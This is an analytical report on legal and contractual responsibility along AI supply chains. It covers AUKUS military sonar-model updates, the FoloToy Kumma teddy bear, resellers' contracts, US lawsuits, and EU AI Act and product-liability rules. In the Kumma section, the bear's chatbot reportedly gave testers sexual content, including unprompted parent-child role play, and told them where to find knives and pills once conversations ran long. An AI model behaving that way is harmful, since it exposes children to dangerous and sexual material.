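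It is debatable whether the P-8 algorithms need such a review. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), Wing Commander Conroy of the Royal Australian Air Force called the AI "a helper, not a decider" and said that operators were always in control. A program that only points out interesting sounds seems more like a listening aid than a weapon. But P-8s also carry torpedoes, and in wartime the crew might attack what the program has identified. The case for a review is much stronger if the crew relies on the program to tell an enemy submarine from a neutral one.

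In March 2026 Australia's defence department committed to legal reviews when it acquires AI. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, noted that it is still unsettled whether a decision-support system needs another review when someone updates, retrains or replaces its model. It proposed that the department publish a trigger for such reviews.

In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends a new review when a state alters a weapon's function. It also advises a state that buys a weapon not to simply adopt another state's legal conclusion. On this view, a British review would not relieve Australia of its own duty to review, though Australia could ask for the British test results. Neither recommendation fully settles what to do when software keeps the same function but performs it differently.

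Suppose the program checks 10,000 sounds a month, of which 10 come from submarines. The first version finds nine of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sounds, or about 100, so about one alert in 12 is a real submarine. Britain retrains the model, which now finds all 10 but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other sounds, so only about one alert in 21 is real. The program's function has not changed. The new version may well be better for a crew with time to check each alert, but it could be worse for a tired crew in a war, who may fire at a false alarm.

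A full legal review of every update would be impractical if updates arrived weekly. The partners could agree on a fixed set of test recordings and a maximum rate of false alarms, and each government's lawyers could approve any version that stayed within that rate. An update that exceeded it, or that made the program recommend when to release a torpedo, would need a new review. The recordings would have to include quiet and unfamiliar submarines, or a model could pass the test while missing the submarines that matter most.

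The three countries also describe the human role differently. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while British policy on military AI refers to "appropriate human oversight". According to The Cove, Australia has not chosen between such wordings in its published doctrine, so in practice its commanders follow whichever standard a partner has built into a targeting tool. An update could therefore change the standard Australians follow. For example, an American engineer might remove a screen on which the operator confirms each identification. The submarine-finding part of the model would stay the same, but the Australian reviewers may have relied on that screen.

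The Cove's article also suggested that units flag any recommended target that comes from a partner's model or a recently updated one. The flag would require more documentation and could trigger a review afterwards, without stopping the strike. A commander would at least know that the software had changed, but would still need time to doubt the recommendation in order to stop the strike.

### What each partner can stop

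A partner can refuse to install an update on its own machines. Microsoft could keep an older OpenAI model in one of its products, and the Royal Air Force could keep the previous algorithm on its nine P-8s, assuming it controls what runs on them. But the old version may be less accurate or may stop working with the other partner's systems.

Stopping the other partner from using the update is much harder. If Britain rejects an American version of the P-8 algorithm, American crews can still run that version on data from British sonobuoys. To prevent this, Britain would have to withhold the data and lose some of the help with finding submarines that made the partnership attractive. OpenAI is in a weaker position than Britain once Microsoft has a model's weights, because Microsoft can run the model without further data from OpenAI.

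Neither Britain nor OpenAI can easily take back what it has already shared. Suppose Britain helps train the algorithm in peacetime, and the United States later uses it to sink submarines in a war that Britain considers unlawful. Britain could stop sending data and improvements, but the American copies would keep working. Under the rule on aid or assistance, Britain would take a greater legal risk by sending a new version after the war began than it took by helping in peacetime.

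On paper, Microsoft and OpenAI had the clearer rule about when new consent was needed. A model that crossed a threshold needed a joint review before its first release, but a later change that crossed no threshold apparently did not. The Indian test showed that the rule had little force when one partner could skip the review and the board would not or could not impose a penalty. The AUKUS countries have published no such joint rule. Each state has its own legal duties, but it reviews the software only to decide whether its own forces may use it.

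A better agreement would tie consent to a numbered version and a stated use. For example, OpenAI might approve one version of GPT-4 for a test on 1,000 volunteers, and Microsoft would have to ask again before using a retrained version or opening the test to the public. The partners could also build the software to run only after both had signed that version electronically. Microsoft engineers with the weights and code might be able to remove this lock, but they could not then claim to have overlooked the review. AUKUS crews would need an emergency exception, since a missing signature should not disable a patrol aircraft while a submarine is approaching a convoy.

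The AUKUS governments have good reason to keep the algorithms secret, because an enemy that knew which sounds the model missed could design a quieter submarine or sail its submarines differently. But the governments could publish who must approve an update, and whether each country does its own review, without revealing anything about those sounds. Microsoft and OpenAI have even less reason to hide their board's voting rules, which wouldn't help a rival build a chatbot.

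## A talking toy and the resale of model access

Microsoft holds copies of OpenAI's models, so it does not need OpenAI's help to run them. A company that only buys access over the internet has no copy, and the model's developer can cut it off at once. OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a Singapore company whose talking teddy bear, Kumma, had discussed sex and knives with testers, in November 2025. FoloToy was selling the bear again within two weeks.

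### What the bear told its testers

Kumma cost $99 and had a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. A language model composed its replies. The default was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but owners could choose another model on a website.

The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, bought Kumma and three other toys to test, but one of the others could not stay online. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) compared Kumma with the remaining two, a stuffed rocket called Grok from the company Curio (unrelated to Elon Musk's chatbot) and a small wheeled robot called Miko 3. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

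In the short exchanges, all three toys usually avoided sex, drugs and violence. But Kumma said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the user to ask an adult. In longer conversations, its safeguards failed. When a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear listed sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In another conversation, it brought up, unprompted, sexual role play between teachers and students and between parents and children.

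The testers were adults, and they thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The toys' answers to the same question also varied, so the published replies are only a sample. Still, a parent would reasonably expect a teddy bear to change the subject when asked such questions.

Another company's model produced some of the output the testers complained about. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) mentioned advice on lighting matches when it explained why OpenAI suspended FoloToy. But the bear was running a model from the French company Mistral when it gave its step-by-step instructions for striking a match, so OpenAI had no way to see or stop that conversation.

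Comparing the toys suggests that the toy maker's own choices matter a great deal. Curio's rocket also appeared to rely partly on OpenAI, yet it kept refusing certain topics in long conversations. Miko 3 normally remembered nothing from one question to the next, which made it a duller companion but gave conversations less opportunity to drift into unsuitable topics. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a toy maker that read this could have ended each conversation after a few minutes.

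### The suspension and the return

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had suspended FoloToy. OpenAI told Fox Business (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*) that its policies prohibit any use of its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18", and that it monitors developers and enforces these rules. But it seems to have acted against FoloToy only after outsiders had bought the bear and talked to it.

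FoloToy first promised to withdraw Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products and began a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. The bear was on sale again by 27 November, according to a photo caption in The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025). The news agency AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of FoloToy's suspension, and it is unclear whether FoloToy later regained access.

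FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* described the pause in sales as the company's own choice, not a regulatory requirement. No regulator is known to have ordered it, but OpenAI cut off the bear's default model at about the same time. FoloToy said it had tightened its rules on content and topics, and that owners could not change these protections. It also said its toys do not rely on any single model supplier by default. This makes sense for a business that has just lost a supplier, but it also means that no single supplier can keep the toy off the market.

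When PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025, it no longer explained kinks or how to light a match, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that in PIRG's tests a year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for longer. OpenAI's decision may have contributed to these improvements, but so may the bad publicity and the audit. Switching suppliers would not have been enough, since the Mistral model had also given dangerous advice.

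### Other toys and other refusals in 2026

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, and two failed badly. A $120 panda from GoLabs listed ten places to find knives. A plastic bunny from Alilo, which sellers market for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. Daily Voice noted that both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had in 2025.

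Alilo's bunny also shows how little a model maker may know about who uses its model. After PIRG criticised the toy in December 2025, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from Alilo's web domain. The bunny could still have used an OpenAI model, because Alilo could have bought access through a reseller, whose name would have been on the account.

In March 2026 PIRG tested how carefully model makers check new developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then used three platforms to build a chatbot that imitated a teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes on each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms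 as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic's questions did not stop the testers, so model makers also have to act on the answers.

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, many advertised for children of three although the listing's age setting was 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires outside sellers to comply with the law, and eBay said it continually reviews its policies. Neither promised to suspend sales. But the toy blog toynews-online.biz reported in *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had moved to withdraw two of the toys PIRG had tested. The blog also reported that California would pause sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 from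 1 January.

Lawmakers elsewhere have done less. In March, American senators sent a letter urging the Federal Trade Commission to act against any toy company that used unfair or deceptive practices (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). On 3 December, consumer advocates were still asking other states for bans (Common Dreams, *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*, 2026).

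### What each company can see, change and stop

A model may pass through several companies before it reaches a child. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that no company in such a chain sees all of it. The model's developer knows where the model tends to fail but not how others will use it. The companies that adapt it are often smaller and less technically capable, but their choices affect the setting in which harm occurs. The research received funding from Microsoft, which itself sells model access. The table applies the paper's reasoning to a toy like Kumma.

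| | Can usually see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The text sent to its model and the account that sent it | The model and its general safeguards | The account's access |
| Cloud host or reseller | Its customers' names, payments and volume of traffic | Which models it offers, and any filters it adds | Its own customers' access |
| Toy maker | Complaints, and conversations if it stores them | The bear's instructions, filters, model and length of conversations | The chatbot in every bear, and sales |
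| Shop | Listings, reviews and returns | Age labels and warnings on its site | Its own sales, but not bears already in homes |
| Parent | Whatever they overhear or the app shows | The settings the toy maker offers | Their own child's bear |

The child hears all of the toy's answers but is the least able to recognise a bad one. Parents also have little information about the toy before they buy it. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, complained in January that companies say too little about which models their toys use and how they test them.

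The toy maker has the most practical control. It knows that the user is probably a child, and it can shorten conversations, add filters or change the model. But it may be a small company with few safety staff and a strong wish to sell the toy before Christmas. The model maker has more expertise but may see only text, so it may not be able to tell whether a question about where to find bleach comes from a child or a cleaning company.

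Resale makes it harder for a model maker to stop one harmful product without cutting off other customers. Suppose a reseller buys access through one account and serves 200 customers, one of which makes a talking toy rabbit. If the model maker learns that the rabbit is giving children dangerous advice, it can ask the reseller to cut off that customer. If the reseller refuses, the model maker has to either leave the rabbit running or cut off all 200 customers, which might include a hospital. A better contract would require the reseller to attach a customer number to every request and to declare which products are for children. The model maker could then block only the rabbit, without learning any child's name.

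Such checks would also give the model maker knowledge that a court might later hold against it, much as can happen to a defence ministry that maintains a shared model. This gives the model maker a reason not to check, which the law could weaken by treating a failure to ask about children as carelessness.

### How many AI incidents involve a chain

The largest recent count of AI incidents leaves it unclear how common such chains are. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, collected from three public databases. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the provider and the deployer of each system from the incident record and the articles it cited. The provider is the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A smaller model repeated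 the work on a tenth of the incidents, and a person checked 100. The two models agreed less often about deployers than about providers, which suggests news reports are often vague about who was using a system.

The study's main results do not include the share of incidents in which the provider and the deployer were different organisations. Even if they did, that share would not count cases like Kumma, because under the study's rules FoloToy would be the bear's provider, OpenAI would be a component supplier, and a parent who uses the bear at home would not be a deployer.

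The researchers' main analysis covers 1,901 incidents that they could match to companies' filings with the American securities regulator. Counting component suppliers as well added 53 more. The count leaves out companies that do not file with the regulator, so it does not measure how often chains occur. One such company is OpenAI, which the study links to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

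The researchers found that companies that had only provided the system had already warned investors about that type of risk in 58 per cent of incidents, compared with 24 per cent for companies that had only deployed someone else's system. They suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which may not cover changes a provider makes to an AI system without telling them. Deployers may also know less about the risks.

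The databases can also overstate harm. The OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Harmful Content and Privacy Risks* (2025), an entry partly written by AI, labels the toys' behaviour as direct harm to children. But the people who heard Kumma's answers in PIRG's tests were adult researchers.

### How contracts pass the risk along

A usage policy gives the supplier a reason to end access, and it can also shift responsibility for harm to the customer. OpenAI referred PIRG to a policy that requires developers to "keep minors safe" and forbids exposing them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also confirmed that nobody under 13 may use its models. Murray and colleagues asked why it then lets toy makers put those models into products for younger children. OpenAI seems to rely on the toy maker to make the product safe, although it was unclear whether developers had to use its tools for detecting harmful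 content.

Google's developer terms were stricter in 2025, barring anyone from building its Gemini models into a service aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. A talking teddy bear plainly breaks this rule, yet PIRG's testers could build one on Google's platform within minutes. Google would have had a clear reason to cut off their access, but only after they had started.

Other terms determine who pays. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 capped its total liability to a customer at what the customer had paid it in the previous twelve months. Customers had to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims about their own applications or about uses that broke OpenAI's policies. In return, OpenAI indemnified customers against claims that its service infringed intellectual property. Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 had a similar twelve-month cap and also protected customers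 against intellectual property claims. Suppliers revise these terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

Suppose a toy maker paid a model supplier $20,000 over the past year, and a court orders the toy maker to pay an injured child's family $1 million. The toy maker believes a fault in the model caused the injury. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at the past twelve months' fees, the toy maker could recover at most $20,000 under it. If the family sued the supplier instead and won, the supplier could demand the whole $1 million from the toy maker under an indemnity like OpenAI's.

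The indemnity would be worth little if the toy maker went bankrupt, so a model maker that wants protection should require toy makers to carry insurance. Because the insurer would have to pay claims, it would also have reason to ask how the toy behaves after an hour of conversation.

These contracts protect the developer well against its customers but do little for the child. Protection against copyright claims matters to a publisher, but a toy maker's main risk is that the toy hurts someone. It is reasonable for the toy maker to cover the results of its own design, but harder to justify making it cover faults in a model that it cannot inspect and the supplier may replace.

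### American suits against suppliers further up the chain

The best-known American ruling on an upstream AI supplier is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company, and in August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and hired them back. Google replied that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

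On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue, including claims against Google. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The ruling left two grounds on which Google could be held liable.

One was product liability for the maker of a component. In American law, such a supplier can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. A company that sells ordinary screws to a toy factory would normally not be liable, but one that helps design a toy around a dangerous screw might be. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed staff, technology and money to the app's development.

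The other was aiding and abetting, which requires that the helper knew of the wrong and gave substantial assistance. Garcia alleged that Google knew about the technology's dangers and still supplied the computing services the app needed. This resembles the rule on aid or assistance between states, where the helper's knowledge also matters as much as the help.

At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are correct and asks only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that any of this was true. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders do not know whether Google paid anything or how the companies divided the cost.

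A family harmed by a toy like Kumma would probably find OpenAI harder to sue than Google was. OpenAI sold FoloToy access to a general model, and there is no sign that it helped design the bear. The family could argue that the model was defective because its safeguards weakened in long conversations. OpenAI would answer that it had disclosed this weakness and had required developers to protect minors. A claim for aiding and abetting would depend heavily on timing. OpenAI may have known nothing about the bear before PIRG's report, but the claim would have been much stronger if it had kept supplying the model for the same bear for months afterwards.

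Another kind of upstream supplier has faced a claim under agency law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California in July 2024 let a claim proceed that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). That case concerns discrimination in hiring, and it would be a stretch to call OpenAI the toy maker's agent just because its model composes the bear's replies.

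California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns the developer's own conduct. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

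The case will therefore probably not decide how a model maker and a toy maker should divide a loss. But the claim about misleading statements could matter for toys if it succeeds. After the Kumma tests, OpenAI said publicly that it monitors developers to make sure nobody uses its services to harm minors. If a state showed that such a statement was misleading, OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing to a toy maker's promise in a contract.

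## European law on the supply chain

American courts are deciding case by case how far a model's supplier is responsible for products built on it, while the European Union has written general rules in two laws. The AI Act places duties on companies that build, sell or use certain AI systems. Authorities can fine companies that neglect these duties, but the fines do not compensate people harmed by the systems. An injured person can claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

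### Duties under the AI Act

The Act treats a general-purpose model separately from the AI systems that companies build on it. The same language model might power a chatbot, a hiring tool and a glucose meter. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are of two kinds. Some are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that an outside body must assess before sale, such as many medical devices. Others are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or university admissions.

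| Role | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform the firms that build on it. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test and document the system, make human oversight possible, and show before sale that it meets the requirements | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
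| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and report serious incidents | Same dates as for the provider |

A provider that builds on another company's model depends heavily on what that company tells it. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for tools that read CVs and rank applicants. They noted that the firm selling such a tool is responsible for its final compliance but may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the maker of a closed model. For example, the firm may have to explain why the tool ranks women lower without knowing what text the model was trained on.

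### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 deals with companies further down the chain. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other company takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies may agree by contract to divide the duties differently
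- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

A company can change an AI system's purpose without modifying the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chatbot system and sends it job descriptions and batches of CVs with a carefully written prompt. The chatbot returns a ranked shortlist. By using the chatbot this way, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring tool.

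The law is less clear when an employer buys the same chatbot as an office assistant and its personnel staff start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, but still rank the applicants by hand. Schnurr warned that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The warning suits large software companies and their customers, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared. It is still fair, because an employer with 30 staff can't realistically carry out a provider's assessment of a chatbot. But systematically comparing candidates comes very close to evaluating them, which is one of the uses in Annex III.

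Whether a modification counts as substantial depends largely on what the original provider planned for. Schnurr described a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis, it has probably become the provider. If it only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using the seller's own settings, it is unclear whether it has become the provider, even though the change could affect who gets an interview. The seller can influence the outcome by choosing how many future changes to cover in its first assessment. A narrow assessment is cheaper for the seller and makes a customer's change more likely to count as substantial.

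A firm that retrains a general-purpose model does not usually become the maker of a new one. Under the Commission's rough test, it does if the retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which few customers could afford.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It is best known for delaying the rules for Annex III uses, which would have applied from August 2026, and those for regulated products, which would have applied from August 2027, because the technical standards that companies need were late. Most of the standards are still missing. Only one, on quality management, had come out by October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

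The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so no company has to follow the article before 2 December 2027, although its amended text is already in force. Systems on the market before that date are also exempt until someone significantly changes their design, and a single unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without having to comply. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers must comply by August 2030.

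In exchange for the delay, companies at the end of the chain get clearer rights. When a customer becomes the new provider, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must also agree in writing on what information and help the provider will receive, and the amended paragraph now names suppliers of AI models. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

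Other amendments narrow the Act. A component used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Act's full requirements no longer apply to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the separate machinery rules by August 2028.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A user breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, while a seller breaks it by selling a system for that use, or by selling one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images. The safeguards can include usage restrictions, filters and abuse detection, but together they must reliably prevent the images, so a usage policy that nobody enforces would be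 unlikely to meet the standard.

Supervision also depends on who makes each part. If the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office generally supervises both. If an unrelated firm builds the system, a national authority usually supervises that firm while the AI Office supervises the model's maker, so neither authority automatically sees the whole supply chain.

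### What happens when a customer ignores a ban

A model maker that has clearly forbidden high-risk uses of its system does not have to cooperate with a customer that ignores the ban. Before the Omnibus, this exemption mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation.

The customer has all of a provider's duties but no right to the help it needs to fulfil them. It will probably fail to show that its system meets the requirements, and it is not allowed to sell the system unless it can. The law in effect gives the maker's limit some support, at least against customers that care about complying. But one that ignores the law can still sell an unassessed system, and the applicants the system rejects will not know that it was never assessed.

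A provider may not qualify for the exemption just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Stating an exclusion is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that many makers of general-purpose products advertise them for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

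This could change who the provider is. Suppose a chatbot company's terms prohibit screening job applicants, but its website shows a recruiter using the chatbot to sort CVs. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the chatbot was high-risk from the start and the company was already its provider. The rule about changing a system's purpose would then not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The customer would take over the provider's duties only if it put its own name on the chatbot or substantially modified it. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on Article 25.

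The duty to sign a written agreement should be clarified, because it has no exemption for a supplier that forbids the use in question. Under a literal reading, a model maker could be fined for failing to agree on how to support a use it had prohibited. The sensible reading is that the maker did not supply its model for that system.

The exemption also depends only on what the maker specified beforehand. A maker that learns in March that a customer is running a forbidden hiring tool, and still sells that customer access in September, seems to keep the exemption. It would be better if the maker lost the exemption when it failed to investigate and cut off access within a reasonable time, because otherwise it can collect fees from a use it has officially banned.

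### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a law from 1985, when few products contained software. A claimant must still prove a defect and the damage it caused, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires.

Software, including AI systems, now expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects the software causes in that product. Victims can recover for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and private data.

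An injured person may be able to sue several companies:

- the manufacturer of the product
- the maker of a defective component that made the whole product defective; a component can be software or an online service the product needs in order to work
- a company that substantially modified the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplied it
- if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or failing those a company that stores and ships the goods
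- a shop, if it does not name a liable company or its own supplier within a month of being asked

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs contribution between them. A contract cannot limit or exclude their liability to the victim, but it can divide the cost among them. For example, a manufacturer can agree to waive its right to recover costs from a small firm whose software it uses.

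The most useful changes for victims concern evidence. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must presume that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

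The second of these connects the two laws. The AI Act gives victims no compensation, but if a provider skips a safety requirement under the Act, a court could presume its product defective.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. In June, about a third had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Baird (2026) found that by September three of the 27 had finished and twelve more had drafts. A correction to the directive has made it start one day earlier, so it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December rather than after 9 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains.

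A victim in a country that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where the wording allows, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay. Both are weaker than a clear national rule that lets the victim ask a court for the company's test results.

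### A glucose meter built on a forbidden model

Suppose in 2029 a Belgian company buys access to a general language model from an American developer. The developer excludes medical uses in its terms, on its website and in its technical documents. The Belgian company still retrains the model to recommend insulin doses and sells it under its own name inside a glucose meter. The meter tells a user who needs 4 units of insulin to take 40. She survives with brain damage, and her losses come to €2 million.

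Under the AI Act, the meter company is the provider because it developed the system, sells it under its own name, and changed the purpose of a general-purpose product. It needed an outside assessment of the meter before selling it. The model's developer owes the usual duties for its model but probably did not have to help the meter company, because it had consistently excluded medical use. The user has no duties, since a private person using a product at home is not a deployer. A hospital that used the meter on its patients would be a deployer.

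Her claim for compensation against the meter company is strong. A tenfold overdose is an obvious malfunction and typically causes dangerously low blood sugar. If the company skipped the assessment, a court has another reason to presume a defect. The company's breach of its contract with the developer does not affect her claim.

Suing the developer would be much harder. She would have to show that the model itself was defective and that its defect made the meter defective. If the retraining introduced the error, the developer can argue that the fault did not exist when it supplied the model. If the original model already tended to drop decimal points, she has a better case, but the developer will argue that nobody should expect a general language model to calculate insulin doses. The ban supports this argument but does not settle it, because courts also consider foreseeable misuse. The argument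 would look weak if the developer had known for a year that customers were building dosing tools.

The table shows who would pay under different findings. The 75 to 25 split is only an illustration, because national law determines how liable companies share a loss.

| What the court finds | Who must pay the user | Who bears the €2 million in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The retraining caused the error | The meter company | The meter company |
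| The model was already defective, and the company failed to test it | Either company, for the full amount | The meter company €1.5 million, the developer €0.5 million |
| The same, and the company had promised the developer an indemnity | Either company, for the full amount | The meter company |
| The model was already defective, and the meter company is bankrupt | The developer, for the full amount | The developer |

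If the meter company paid first, it could have trouble recovering even the developer's quarter. A contract might cap the developer's liability at twelve months' fees, and the ban on such limits protects only the victim. The developer would also point out that the company had broken its terms. If the retraining caused the error and the company went bankrupt, the user could be left with nothing. EU medical device law requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover to pay claims, but the Product Liability Directive has no general insurance requirement. A family hurt by an imported toy like Kumma could sue the importer, if there was one, but the importer might be a very small business.

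The date of sale also matters. If the meter were sold in 2027, the new liability rules would apply but the AI Act's high-risk rules would not, so she would have to rely on breaches of medical device law. If it were placed on the market in November 2026, the older liability rules would apply, and it was less certain under those rules that software counted as a product.

### Harm that the two laws leave out

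How far product liability covers bad advice from a chatbot is unsettled. The directive treats software as a product, but not information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The glucose meter is different because calculating the dose is part of its function. A general chatbot that gives the same wrong dose falls between the two, but courts should probably treat it more like the meter because its software produces the answer for one particular user.

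People harmed in other ways get much less from the directive. A hiring tool that rejects a woman because of her sex is high-risk under the AI Act, but losing a job opportunity is neither an injury nor damage to property. She would have to use discrimination law or prove fault under national rules. The directive also doesn't make a deployer liable merely for using a defective system, so a patient would need another legal basis to sue a careless hospital. National claims based on contract or fault remain available.

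The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these claims by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Technology trade associations had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made it unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, condemned the withdrawal. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, had complained in 2022 that the proposal did too little, because consumers would still have to prove that a company was at fault.

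The trade associations have a good argument about physical injuries, for which the revised directive is better than the withdrawn proposal would have been. Their argument does not hold for the rejected job applicant. Under the proposal, she would have had to prove fault, as BEUC said, but she could at least have asked for the records.

Chains of AI systems cause a different difficulty. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four systems from four suppliers. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first supplier then updates its system within its approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores it was never tested on and may miss a patient who is getting worse. No supplier has substantially modified anything, and the first can show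 that its product improved. Nobody may notice the problem unless the hospital or the alarm system's supplier tests the systems together.

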